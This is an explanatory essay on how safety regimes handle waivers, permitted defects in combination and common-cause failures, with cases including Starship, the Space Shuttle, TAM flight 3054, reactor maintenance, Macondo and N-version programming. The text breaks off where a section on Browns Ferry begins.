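In 2024 the FAA let SpaceX count the risk of one flight against two limits. On Starship's early test flights from Texas, the ship's engines cut off just before it reached orbital speed, so it fell back towards the Indian Ocean whether or not they fired again. The FAA treated these flights as suborbital, so a single limit of 100 expected casualties per million launches applied from lift-off to final impact. An orbital mission that returns has one limit of that size for the launch and another for the reentry.

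SpaceX asked for two limits in April, hoping to use them from the fourth flight. The FAA had not decided by that flight in June, but granted the request on 31 July for the fifth flight and later ones on a similar path. It explained its reasons in a notice in the Federal Register (2024).

The FAA found that the flight did not fully fit the suborbital or the orbital category. On a suborbital flight, the point where the vehicle would land if its engines stopped (ignoring air resistance) must stay on the Earth's surface, but Starship's leaves the surface for a few seconds. An orbital flight must reach an orbit whose lowest point is at least 130 km up, and Starship's does not. The FAA judged the path to be more like an orbital one.

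The main safety argument was that an orbital flight would be more dangerous. A Starship that failed in orbit could come down almost anywhere beneath its path. The FAA estimated that, at that stage of development, the public risk from such a random reentry would be 40 to 50 times the limit, or 0.004 to 0.005 expected casualties. If Starship stopped just short of orbit, SpaceX could predict with high certainty that any dangerous debris would fall in the open ocean between Madagascar and Australia. The FAA concluded that, given Starship's flight history, the public would face less risk under the two limits than from an orbital mission with a separate reentry.

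The law also requires that a waiver be in the public interest and not jeopardise national security or foreign policy interests. The FAA identified no national security or foreign policy implications. On the public interest, it cited a letter from NASA, which needs Starship to land astronauts on the Moon and considered rapid test flights critical to that programme.

The comparison with an orbital flight is a good argument. Insisting on one limit might have encouraged SpaceX to go into orbit sooner. An orbital flight is more dangerous, but it could have met its two limits more easily because neither covers an uncontrolled fall from orbit.

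But the separate limit for reentry depends on a health check in orbit, and the FAA acknowledged that the near-orbital path does not include one. SpaceX received the second limit anyway, and the main protection is that the debris falls in the ocean. If that makes the reentry risk very small, it is unclear why reentry needed a full separate limit. The notice gives no calculated risk for either phase, so readers cannot tell how much of the extra allowance SpaceX needed.

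The FAA still limited the total risk. The launch and reentry must each stay within 100 per million, and the whole flight within 200. The whole-flight limit adds a constraint if the FAA rounds these risks to one significant figure, as it normally does. Each phase could then reach almost 150, for a total of almost 300, but the whole-flight limit would keep the total below 250. The original single limit would have kept it below 150.

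Each of these limits applies to a single flight, so they do not cap the risk from a year of flights. If SpaceX flew 25 times a year at 200 expected casualties per million flights, the expected number of casualties would be 0.005 a year.

Before the Starship exception, SpaceX had received a waiver for its Dragon capsule, according to the FAA's *Waiver of Acceptable Mission Risk Restriction for Reentry and a Reentry Vehicle* (2010).

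### The Space Shuttle's waivers

Exceptions can accumulate over years, much as small increases in risk can accumulate across changes to a reactor or releases of an AI model. After the loss of Columbia, investigators counted the exceptions under which NASA had been flying the Space Shuttle. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives these figures:

| Entries in the Shuttle's Critical Items List | Number |
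|---|---|
| All entries | 5,396 |
| Entries rated Criticality 1 or 1R, for failures that would destroy the orbiter and kill the crew | 4,222 |
| Criticality 1 or 1R entries with waivers | 3,233 |
| Waivers nobody had reviewed for ten years | More than 36%, or over 1,160 |

NASA granted a waiver whenever it could not redesign or replace a part on the list. The R stands for redundant and marks parts whose backups would also have to fail before the orbiter was lost. Some of the 3,233 waivers were therefore for parts that could not have destroyed the orbiter by failing alone.

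The total risk depends on how likely those failures were. If each waived item had a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of destroying the orbiter on a given flight, the total risk per flight would be about 1 in 309. At 1 in 100,000 each, it would be about 1 in 31. An official reviewing one waiver would have had trouble telling these probabilities apart, since even at the higher one, a single item would probably cause no accident in hundreds of flights.

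According to the Board, no office or person in the programme's management was responsible for assessing risk above the subsystem level. Boeing analysed hazards for the contractor that ran the Shuttle, but from 2001 the programme no longer required it to analyse the vehicle as a whole. The waiver records were little help because only the most expert users could search them effectively.

The reasons for granting waivers were also weak. In 1988 a committee reviewing the Shuttle's risk management after Challenger found few formal criteria for approving waivers. Decisions depended almost entirely on the written case for keeping the existing design, and that case seemed biased towards proving the design safe. Fifteen years later, the Board found hazard reports that accepted a risk "based on experience from previous flights".

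NASA accepted the foam hazard in a similar way. The Critical Items List included the heat shield, and a hazard report covered debris strikes. On one flight in 2002, foam came off the tank and hit a booster. At the review before the next flight, NASA repeated earlier assessments and approved the launch. NASA did not discuss the incident at the review before Columbia's last flight.

The number of critical items and waivers is a poor measure of risk, because it can also rise when engineers look harder for problems. The Board took it as a sign that risk had grown substantially, which is plausible. Counts also differ between sources. According to Space.com's *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*, the newspaper *Florida Today* reported only 1,672 waivers for flaws that could destroy the orbiter, twice as many as at the time of Challenger. The newspaper may have used a narrower category.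 When NASA later reduced the number, its deputy Shuttle manager, Wayne Hale, said it had removed "the clutter and out-of-date paperwork". Deleting outdated waivers makes the rest easier to manage but does not make the Shuttle safer.

For comparison, the Board looked at SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme for preventing submarines from flooding. SUBSAFE grants few waivers. A manager who wants to change a requirement needs approval from both the organisation with final technical authority and the one that checks compliance, and neither has to meet the manager's budget or schedule. NASA could also have given every waiver an expiry date, so that someone would have had to justify it again or fix the part.

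### Dividing hazards without hiding risk

Engineers have to divide hazards, because a faulty charger and a leaking hatch need different safeguards, different tests and probably different people to look after them. But the division should not affect who signs or whether the system passes.

A programme can fix the level of detail for defining hazards before anyone estimates a probability. For the patrol boat, it might define one hazard as a fire in one compartment from any cause. The sensor, cell, charger and seawater are then listed as causes in one entry. Each cause can have its own engineer and test, but the entry has one probability and one signature. An engineer who wants to split the entry into four would have to ask for a change to the definition, which is much more noticeable than adding three rows.

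This is harder to enforce when several companies write the entries. The battery supplier and the engine builder may each list a fire that could kill the same people in the same compartment. Someone therefore has to group the entries by the final harm and score each group as one hazard. A programme could do this using the accident descriptions already in its log.

Airliner certification groups faults by their effect. Loss of all pitch control, for example, is one failure condition with one limit, however many faults could cause it. If a manufacturer could list it separately for each fault, each new entry would add another allowance of one in a billion per flight hour.

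Grouping still leaves room for argument, because an engineer can define a harm narrowly, for example by putting port-side and starboard-side fires in separate groups. The programme should also add up the risks across all the groups. Dividing an entry correctly doesn't change this sum. If the sum is lower in a new version of the log, a reviewer can ask which new safeguard or better estimate explains the drop. If none does, the new version probably omits part of the risk.

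The sum can be calculated only if the entries contain probabilities, and many software entries do not. For those, a programme could count entries instead, for example by sending any group with four or more Serious entries to the official who accepts High risks. This rule is crude and would sometimes waste a senior official's time. An engineer could also avoid it by stopping at three entries, so the programme would still need to set how detailed entries should be first.

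## Permitted defects in combination: aircraft dispatch, reactor maintenance and offshore drilling

Adding up the risks in a hazard log gives the wrong total if one defect makes another more dangerous. An airliner can fly safely with one of its two engine-driven generators broken if the auxiliary power unit, a small extra engine in the tail, can supply the missing electricity. It can also fly safely without the auxiliary power unit if both generators work. With both defects, it would take off with only one working generator. Each permission depends on equipment that the other allows to be broken.

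Defects can also interact through the people who work around them. Pilots can fly by hand if the autopilot is broken, and control the cabin pressure by hand if its automatic controller is broken. Doing both in bad weather leaves them less attention for anything else. A procedure for one defect can also lead to a mistake in a situation it was not written for.

### Flying with broken equipment

A minimum equipment list states which items on an aircraft may be broken at take-off, and under what conditions. The manufacturer proposes a master list for each type of aircraft, and the regulator approves it. Each airline then writes its own list, which may be stricter than the master list but not looser. Anything that affects airworthiness and is not on the list must work.

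An entry states how many of an item the aircraft has, how many must work, and what the airline must do before flying without the rest. Mechanics may have to lock a faulty valve shut, for example, or pilots may have to avoid icing conditions. Each entry also has a repair category, and in the United States these are:

| Category | Time allowed for the repair, not counting the day of discovery |
|---|---|
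| A | Whatever the entry states |
| B | 3 days |
| C | 10 days |
| D | 120 days |

The manufacturer justifies the list item by item. It must show that the aircraft stays acceptably safe without each item because other equipment does the same job, the crew can do it, or a restriction on the flight makes the item unnecessary. Analysts also consider the worst further failure that could happen in flight while that item is broken. This analysis does not cover a new failure on an aircraft that has two permitted defects.

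Some entries rule out certain combinations. For example, the entry for an engine-driven generator typically requires the auxiliary power unit's generator to work. But a list with 300 items has 44,850 possible pairs, and nobody could write a condition for each. The standard preamble to US master lists therefore makes the airline responsible for considering how several broken items affect each other, the operation of the aircraft and the crew's workload. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation standards, gives similar guidance. Neither sets a general maximum number of broken items or a way to calculate their combined risk.

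In practice, the airline's maintenance controllers and dispatchers make the judgement, and the captain can refuse the aircraft. That power is a real safeguard, because the captain has the current list of defects and will be on board. But the captain may have only a few minutes to decide, with no model of how the defects interact.

### Averaging over engine faults

Regulators do use a calculation for faults in electronic engine controls. Each modern jet engine is run by a computer with two channels, either of which can control the engine alone. Under an arrangement called time-limited dispatch, an airline may fly with certain faults in this computer for a limited number of hours.

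The usual target is an average of no more than 10 losses of thrust control per million engine hours, including hours flown with faults. The rate must also stay below 100 per million hours in any faulty state in which the aircraft is allowed to take off.

Suppose an engine control loses thrust control 6 times per million hours when everything works and 80 times per million when one channel is out (the figures are invented). A channel fails after 10,000 hours on average, and the airline always takes the full 250 hours it has for the repair. The engine then spends 250 of every 10,250 hours, or 2.4%, with one channel:

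average rate = 0.976 × 6 + 0.024 × 80 ≈ 7.8 per million hours

This meets the target. If the airline had 1,000 hours for the repair, the average would be 12.7, which is too high. The longest repair time that meets the target is about 570 hours.

The average includes many hours with no fault, so it understates the risk on a flight that has one. While a channel is out, the engine is 13 times as likely as normal to lose thrust control. If both engines of a twin-engine aircraft have the fault, and they fail independently, the chance of losing thrust control on both in the same hour is almost 180 times normal. Each engine's rate is still under 100 per million, and its average is still 7.8.

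### One failure from catastrophe

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2022), a proposed rule on airliner systems, distinguishes average risk from specific risk. Average risk is the risk on a typical flight by aircraft of a given model. Specific risk is the risk on a particular flight due to a condition present on that flight, such as an undetected failure.

Hidden failures matter because a crew may rely on a safeguard that no longer works. In 1991 a Lauda Air Boeing 767 took off with undetected contamination in a valve that controlled a thrust reverser, a device that directs an engine's thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. A short circuit then combined with the contamination to deploy the reverser in flight, and the crash killed 223 people. In its proposal, the FAA acknowledged that its existing rules did not prevent an aircraft from operating with a hidden failure that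 could combine with another to cause an accident.

The final rule, which the FAA (2024) published in August of that year, covers catastrophes that need only two failures, either of which could stay hidden for more than one flight. For each such pair, the manufacturer must show that:

- adding further fault tolerance is impractical
- with the hidden failure already present, the remaining chance of catastrophe is "remote", which in FAA guidance means about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour or less
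- the hidden failures that could combine with a given second failure have a total probability of no more than 1 in 1,000

The limit of one in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition still applies. These invented designs show why a manufacturer needs to check the pair in several ways:

| Chance that the hidden failure is present | Chance of the second failure per flight hour | Average chance of catastrophe per flight hour | Result |
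|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | Fails, because the second failure is too likely |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 billion | Fails, because the hidden failure is too likely |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million | Fails, because the average is too high |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion | Passes, if further fault tolerance is impractical |

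The first design meets the average limit only because the hidden failure is rare. An aircraft with that failure would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe per flight hour.

Regular inspections can keep the probability of a hidden failure low. If a valve fails unnoticed on average once per million hours, inspecting it every 1,000 hours keeps the chance that it is broken at any given time at or below about 1 in 1,000. The 2024 rule requires such inspections where the safety assessment shows they are necessary. The airline industry already did many of them, but US regulations had not required them.

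The FAA had originally wanted to apply the 1 in 1,000 limit to every hidden failure that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition, unless the manufacturer proved that this was impractical. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that the limit would apply even if three or four other failures also had to occur. The FAA moved the figure into its guidance for those cases. Manufacturers must still eliminate such hidden failures where practical, and otherwise minimize how long they stay hidden.

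Garmin also won an exemption from this duty for manufacturers that assume the hidden failure has already happened and still meet the probability limits. This is a cautious way to analyse a combination because it gives no credit for the failure being rare. An airline could apply the same test to a defect permitted by its minimum equipment list, because that defect is certainly present on the flight.

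The rule's immediate effect on new aircraft is probably modest, because European regulators adopted similar criteria in January 2020 and the FAA had been applying most of its own case by case for about 15 years. The rule also covers only the design of aircraft systems, not whether a dispatcher should send an aircraft with a known defect to a particular runway.

### TAM flight 3054

On 17 July 2007, an Airbus A320 operated by the Brazilian airline TAM ran off the runway while landing at Congonhas airport in São Paulo. It crossed a main road and hit a building and a fuel station, killing all 187 people on board and 12 on the ground. According to the accident summary *A320, São Paulo Congonhas Brazil, 2007*, the airline had released the aircraft four days earlier with its right engine's thrust reverser deactivated, as the minimum equipment list allowed.

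The runway was wet, and controllers had told the crew it was slippery. It had reopened less than three weeks earlier after repairs, without the planned grooves. Pilots had complained about it for two days, and another aircraft had had an accident there the day before.

A check that only combined the effects of the deactivated reverser and the wet runway on stopping distance would still have allowed the flight. De Camargo (2012) gives the distances in *Accident Investigation*, a conference paper on the inquiry by Brazil's accident investigation centre, CENIPA. For a wet landing at the highest permitted weight without reversers, the rules required 1,781 metres of runway, and 1,880 were available. Investigators estimated that the aircraft could have stopped in 1,332 metres at its actual weight.

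The flight recorder shows why the aircraft did not stop. The left thrust lever moved to idle just before touchdown and then to reverse. The right lever's recorded position stayed at climb, a setting for normal flight. Because of that signal, the aircraft did not start its automatic brakes or raise its ground spoilers, the wing panels that put more weight on the wheels after landing. The right engine also kept producing power. The pilots noticed that the spoilers had not come up, but did not connect this with the levers. They first pressed the brake pedals about six seconds after touchdown.

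Investigators could not establish from the wreckage whether the right lever was really at climb. They considered whether a mechanical fault had sent the wrong position to the engine or the captain had left the lever at climb by mistake, as pilots had already done in accidents at Bacolod in the Philippines and Taipei in Taiwan. CENIPA reasonably considered the captain's error more likely. FlightGlobal reports that CENIPA estimated the odds of a relevant fault during landing at one in 25 billion flight hours, but that figure relies on the manufacturer's data, so it is not independent evidence.

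The mistake may have come from the procedure for landing with a deactivated reverser. Under an older procedure, the pilot moved both levers to idle, then moved only the working engine's lever to reverse. Some pilots forgot the other lever, so the manufacturer changed the procedure a few months before the accident. FlightGlobal's *Airbus cleared to release TAM accident flight record* describes the new standard procedure, in which the pilot operated both reverser levers. This was simpler, but it added up to 55 metres to the calculated landing distance on a contaminated runway.

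The crew had followed the new procedure correctly on their previous landing. CENIPA thought that the captain, worried about the slippery runway, had probably gone back to the old procedure to save the 55 metres and then forgotten the right-hand lever. If so, the runway's condition made a workaround for the reverser dangerous, even though the runway was long enough.

CENIPA's *Final Report A* (2009) is the official account, and the accident archive BAAA reproduces its list of factors. Each is marked as a contributor or as undetermined:

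| Contributors | Undetermined |
|---|---|
| No effective warning that the levers were in conflicting positions | Whether the captain used the old procedure |
| The pilots' failure to understand why the aircraft was not slowing | Whether he forgot the right lever |
| Weaknesses in training, and a co-pilot with little experience of the A320 | Whether his headache, anxiety or stress affected the landing |
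| The regulator's delay in requiring working reversers at Congonhas | Whether pressure from the airline against diversions affected the decision to land |

The link between the reverser, the runway and the lever is therefore an inference. If a mechanical fault caused the accident, the deactivated reverser may have had little to do with it. But the recorder data show that crews used five different landing procedures while this aircraft flew with the reverser deactivated, which gives some support to the idea that the workaround was confusing.

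A warning for conflicting lever positions could have dealt with the combination. The manufacturer offered one as an option, but this aircraft lacked it. In CENIPA's simulator tests, the warning let crews recognise and correct the problem in time. De Camargo argues that the regulations already required such a warning and that regulators should have made it compulsory.

The other measure was a ban on using Congonhas when the runway was wet if any of an aircraft's reversers was out of action. Brazil's civil aviation authority had been studying such a ban since at least April 2006 and had drafted one by that December, but did not approve it until May 2008. The ban would have kept this aircraft off the wet runway without anyone having to foresee the mistake with the lever.

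### A reactor with two pumps out

Reactor operators can calculate the risk of some combinations of unavailable equipment because they already have a probabilistic safety assessment that includes the plant's main safeguards. They often repair or test safety equipment while the reactor is running. The plant's licence limits how long each important item may be out of service, much as a minimum equipment list does for an aircraft. But several items can be out of service at the same time, each within its own limit.

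The US maintenance rule, 10 CFR 50.65, deals with this in paragraph (a)(4). Since an amendment of 1999 took effect, operators have had to "assess and manage" the increase in risk before they start maintenance. The rule contains no numerical limits. Those come from NUMARC 93-01, an industry guideline that the NRC has endorsed:

| Added chance of core damage from the work | Added chance of a large early release | Response |
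|---|---|---|
| Under 1 in a million | Under 0.1 in a million | Normal work controls |
| 1 to 10 in a million | 0.1 to 1 in a million | Take steps to manage the risk |
| Over 10 in a million | Over 1 in a million | Do not normally enter this state voluntarily |

The added chance of an accident is the increase in its frequency multiplied by the length of the work. Under the guideline, an operator should also think carefully before choosing any state with a core damage frequency above 1,000 per million reactor-years, even briefly.

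The invented reactor has a normal core damage frequency of 20 per million reactor-years. Mechanics want to repair one of its two backup feedwater pumps and one of its emergency injection pumps, and each pump would be out for a week. With one feedwater pump out, the chance that backup feedwater fails when needed rises from 0.0005 to 0.02. With one injection pump out, the chance that injection fails after a pipe break rises from 0.004 to 0.04. The chance that last-resort cooling fails also rises, from 0.1 to 0.3, because it uses the injection pumps too.

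The plant loses its normal feedwater 0.1 times a year. With both pumps out, accidents that start this way have a frequency of 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.3, or 600 per million reactor-years. With only the feedwater pump out it would be 200, and with only the injection pump out it would be 15. Repeating the calculation for the other accident sequences gives these totals:

| Work | Core damage frequency during the work (per million reactor-years) | Added chance of core damage | Response |
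|---|---|---|---|
| Feedwater pump out for a week | 254 | 4.5 in a million | Manage the risk |
| Injection pump out for a week | 68 | 0.9 in a million | Normal controls |
| Both out in the same week | 770 | 14.4 in a million | Do not normally do this voluntarily |

If the mechanics repair the two pumps in successive weeks, the jobs add 5.4 in a million to the risk. Doing them together adds 2.7 times as much, because each pump is part of the backup for the other. A planner who added the two separate results would wrongly expect the combined work to add less than 10 in a million.

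The operator could also keep both pumps out for just under five days and stay within the guideline. But it could get around the guideline by splitting a longer job into parts. If mechanics returned one pump to service for an hour in the middle of the week, each half of the work would add only about 7.2 in a million, so a reviewer should add the halves together.

Operators have to keep the list of what is out of service current. If a diesel generator fails during the week, they have to reassess the plant's risk. The guideline also covers outside conditions, such as severe weather and an unreliable power grid, which can make a planned repair unwise on a particular day. But operators may use qualitative assessments for some work, and no PSA includes every item or every mistake a maintenance crew could make. The plant's own managers usually decide whether the work goes ahead, though NRC inspectors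 can review their assessments.

### Decisions at the Macondo well

Drilling engineers at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico had no comparable calculation. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas escaped from the well and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon rig, killing 11 people. The crew had been preparing to seal the well and leave it for another rig to finish.

The presidential commission on the accident described a series of risky decisions, many of which saved time, in its report, *Deep Water* (2011). Centralisers hold the steel pipe in the middle of the hole so that cement can spread evenly around it. BP used six, although modelling by its cementing contractor, Halliburton, had indicated that more were needed. BP then sent home a team that could have run a detailed test of the cement. It also planned to replace much of the heavy drilling mud with seawater before setting a second cement plug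 higher up. The mud's weight was holding back the oil and gas, so removing it made the well depend on the cement at the bottom.

The main remaining check on that cement was a pressure test. The results were abnormal, but the rig crew and BP's supervisors accepted a mistaken explanation and carried on. Skipping the detailed cement test was easier to defend if the pressure test was reliable, and removing the mud early was easier to defend if the cement was sound.

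Some decisions on the list may not have contributed to the blowout. The evidence indicated that the oil and gas came up inside the pipe, so the shortage of centralisers around the outside may not have mattered. The list also looks more alarming in hindsight, since some of the same choices were presumably made on other wells that did not blow out.

The evidence about BP's decision process is stronger. The commission found no sign that the people responsible had formally compared the risks of their choices with those of the alternatives. BP's engineers reviewed a well's original design and later changes to it, but typically did not review changes to procedures made in the last days or weeks. At Macondo, the plan for leaving the well changed repeatedly in the final week. A separate investigation by the US Coast Guard and the offshore regulator concluded in 2011 that BP had not fully assessed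 the risks of several operational decisions. Without those assessments, nobody could have worked out the combined risk of the decisions.

### What a check on combinations needs

A check on combinations starts with a list of everything currently broken, changed or unusual, including things other than equipment. TAM's records included the deactivated reverser, but the slippery surface was a matter for the airport. At Macondo, the list would have needed to include the small number of centralisers, the skipped test and each change to the plan.

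Someone then needs a model of how the items on the list affect one another. A PSA works well for pumps that share a job, but a model of equipment alone would not have covered the lever error at Congonhas. For human mistakes, prohibiting a few combinations may work better than calculating the risk. A reviewer can also assume that every listed defect is present and ask whether one more failure or mistake would be catastrophic.

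Finally, someone must be able to refuse the combined risk. An airline captain can refuse an aircraft, and a reactor's managers can postpone a repair. But the person who refuses must often answer for the delay. Some TAM crews thought management discouraged diversions, and the BP engineers who could have ordered more tests were also responsible for a well that was over budget and behind schedule. A reviewer from outside the project would find it easier to refuse, provided its managers could not overrule the decision.

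## Common causes and the failure of independence assumptions

Two defects can also have the same cause, such as contaminated oil or a mechanic who repeats a mistake. Multiplying the failure probabilities of separate safeguards can then greatly understate the chance that they all fail. Adding the risks of separate hazards doesn't understate the total risk, even when the hazards share a cause, because Boole's inequality holds whether or not they are independent.

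Suppose a shutdown system has two channels, either of which can stop a machine, and each fails on 1 in 1,000 demands. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 1 in a million chance that both fail on the same demand. The true figure could be as high as 1 in 1,000, if the channels always fail together, or zero, if they never do. An engineer who writes down 1 in a million is therefore assuming that the channels fail independently, even if nobody has checked.

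### The beta factor and its successors

The simplest way to allow for common causes is the beta-factor model. The analyst assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures have causes that disable every channel at once, and that the rest are independent. If each channel fails with probability p, then:

P(both fail) = βp + [(1 − β)p]²

If p is 1 in 1,000 and β is 10%, the first term is 1 in 10,000 and the second is less than 1 in a million. The chance that both channels fail is therefore about 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times what it would be if the channels failed independently.

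| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that two channels fail | Chance that three channels fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1% | About 1 in 91,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | About 1 in 9,900 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| All | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

When 10% of failures have a common cause, adding a third channel barely reduces the chance of losing the system. Halving that share would cut the chance roughly in half.

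The beta-factor model is too pessimistic for larger groups, since a common cause may disable two pumps out of four and leave the others running. The multiple Greek letter model adds a parameter for each further component. β is the chance that a failure also affects at least one other component, γ is the chance that it then reaches a third, and so on. The alpha-factor model works from counts of events. For a group of m components, αₖ is the share of failure events in which exactly k of them fail:

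αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

Suppose engineers have recorded 100 failure events in groups of three pumps. One pump failed in 95 of them, two failed in 3, and all three failed in 2, so the alpha factors are 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. The events include 107 pump failures in total, so there are 2 triple failures for every 107 pump failures. If each pump fails on 1 in 1,000 demands, a demand on the whole group produces 3/1,000 pump failures on average, and the chance of a triple failure is 3/1,000 × 2/107, or about 1 in 18,000. The beta-factor model gives about 1 in 9,000 because it treats the double failures as triple ones.

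For American reactors, the counts come from a database that Idaho National Laboratory maintains for the NRC. Analysts screen reports of equipment failures for common-cause events, code them and calculate the parameters, as the NRC explains in its report on the method. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest estimates, which use data from 2006 to 2020. When a motor-driven pump in a pair fails to start, the other fails with it in about 1.1% of events. For two channels that each fail on 1 in 1,000 demands, that rate would make a joint failure about 22 times as likely as it would be if the channels failed independently.

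The estimate also depends on why the pump failed. It rises from 1.1% to about 3.5% if the cause was environmental, such as heat, smoke or debris. NRC analysts could use such figures when they assess a particular incident, but Ma and colleagues warn that the database's categories often don't match the fault being investigated.

New data are also becoming scarce. The database has 164 common-cause events for 1997 to 2001 (about 33 a year) but only 13 for 2017 to 2020 (about 3 a year). Only two of those 13 disabled a whole group of components. The decline is probably good for safety, but it leaves analysts with little evidence about the failures that matter most. The database also covers one reactor at a time, so it can't show how often a single cause stops the diesel generators of two neighbouring reactors. The laboratory plans a limited study of that question.

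### Two pumps and one uncertain estimate

Two pumps of the same model can share one uncertain estimate of their failure probability even if they stand in separate buildings and have separate power supplies and maintenance crews. Squaring the mean of that estimate then understates the chance that both fail, as it did for the two pumps with a failure probability of either 0.002 or 0.082.

Apostolakis and Kaplan drew attention to this kind of dependence in *Pitfalls in risk calculations* (1981), which *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis* lists among its references. If X is the unknown failure probability that both pumps share, the chance that both fail is the mean of X², and

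mean of X² = (mean of X)² + variance of X

The variance is the amount that squaring the mean leaves out, and it grows with the analyst's uncertainty.

Reactor analysts often describe an uncertain failure probability X with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of X follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The mean of X² is then exp(σ²) times the square of the mean of X. The 95th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so if the 95th percentile of X is ten times its median, σ is ln 10 ÷ 1.645, or about 1.40, and exp(σ²) is about 7. Two pumps that share the same X, with a mean of 1 in 1,000, therefore have about a 7 in a million chance of both failing. With three such pumps, the chance that all fail is more than 300 times the cube of the mean.

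Testing the pumps could change this figure, but moving them further apart would not. If tests narrowed the uncertainty until the 95th percentile was only three times the median, the factor for two pumps would fall from 7 to about 1.6. In a computer simulation, analysts can avoid the error by drawing one value of X in each run and applying it to both pumps. Drawing a separate value for each would treat uncertainty about one pump as unrelated to uncertainty about the other.

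### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Identical copies of a program contain the same mistakes, so running three copies gives no protection against a design fault. In N-version programming, several people or teams each write their own program from the same specification. The system runs them all and uses the majority answer. Advocates expected programmers who worked separately to make different mistakes, and some calculations treated the programs' failures as independent.

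Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. Each of 27 students wrote a program to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities in it. They told the students not to discuss the project with each other, and they accepted each program only after it passed its own set of 200 random tests.

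They then ran all 27 programs on one million random test cases. For each case, they compared each program's 241 results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst failed on slightly under 1% of cases.

Two or more programs failed on the same test case 1,255 times, and twice, eight programs failed on the same case. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply about 126 cases with two or more failures. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, far too large to be chance. The students' universities did not explain it either, since the common faults that Knight and Leveson found in a preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities.

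Some students had made the same mistake. Several programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, for example, and more than one student remembered the case where the angle they form is zero but forgot the case where it is 180 degrees. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Other programs failed together because of faults that looked unrelated. Knight and Leveson eventually traced these joint failures to inputs that led the programs through related parts of the problem.

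Programs whose authors had no contact can still fail together if some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each program has a 10% chance of failing on a hard input, and none fails on an easy one. Each program then fails on 1 in 1,000 inputs overall. Two programs both fail on 1% × 10% × 10% of inputs, or 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate if their failures were independent. The arithmetic is the same as for the two pumps, with input difficulty in place of the unknown failure rate.

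### The dispute over the experiment

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that the programming had been casual, the testing inadequate and the task too small to allow much variety. They also pointed to a UCLA experiment with six programs in six languages. Of the 82 faults removed before those programs were accepted, only one pair was identical.

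Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the UCLA team had counted identical faults, which says little about how often programs fail on the same input. They found no evidence that the team had tested for independence. They also noted that the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed many of the algorithms, so the programmers had less room to differ. On the quality of the programs, they compared published failure rates:

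| Experiment | Programs | Average failure rate of one program | Average failure rate of three programs voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 0.0007 | 0.00004 |
| Kelly's experiment at UCLA | 18 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| NASA and four universities | 20 | 0.006 | 0.0002 |

Kelly's rates may look worse than they should, because he may have chosen difficult test cases. The NASA experiment is better evidence. Its programmers used methods close to those of the six-language experiment, and their programs also did not fail independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991), which Knight and Kelly co-wrote, reports the results. These findings make it hard to blame the 1986 result on careless students.

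Joseph's better objection was that a three-program voting system gives a wrong answer only if the wrong programs agree. Knight and Leveson had counted the system as failed whenever at least two programs failed, even if their wrong answers differed. They replied that a system which produces no answer has still failed. Who is right depends on whether the machine can safely go without an answer. A train can wait at a red light, so Swedish railway engineers who used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg could have the signals turn red whenever the programs disagreed. An aircraft may not be able to do without its flight controls.

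The table also shows that voting helped. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, it reduced failures from about 700 per million cases to about 40, a roughly 17-fold improvement. But given the programs' individual failure rates, voting would have reduced failures to about one per million if the programs had failed independently. A designer who assumed independence would therefore have overestimated the system's reliability by a factor of about 40.

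Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for their particular problem. Their programs were short, at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. They objected to relying on N-version programming for the one-in-a-billion failure rates that airliners require, but they did not conclude that it was useless.

More testing cannot easily settle whether programs fail independently at rates as low as one failure per billion hours. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such rates, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom. A thousand computers running around the clock would need about 114 years to complete a billion hours of testing, in which only one failure would be expected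 at that rate.

Cost also used to limit N-version programming, but language models can now write extra versions cheaply. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun generating many programs from one specification. Versions from the same model may well share more misconceptions than programs written by 27 students, and the same concern applies to AI safeguards built on one model.

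### Browns Ferry

The Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had two redundant divisions of safety equipment, so that one could protect a reactor if the other failed. On 22 March 1975, a worker was using a candle to look for air leaks around the cables in a room below the control room for Units 1 and 2. He held the candle too close to the material sealing one of the gaps, and the material caught fire, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #98*.

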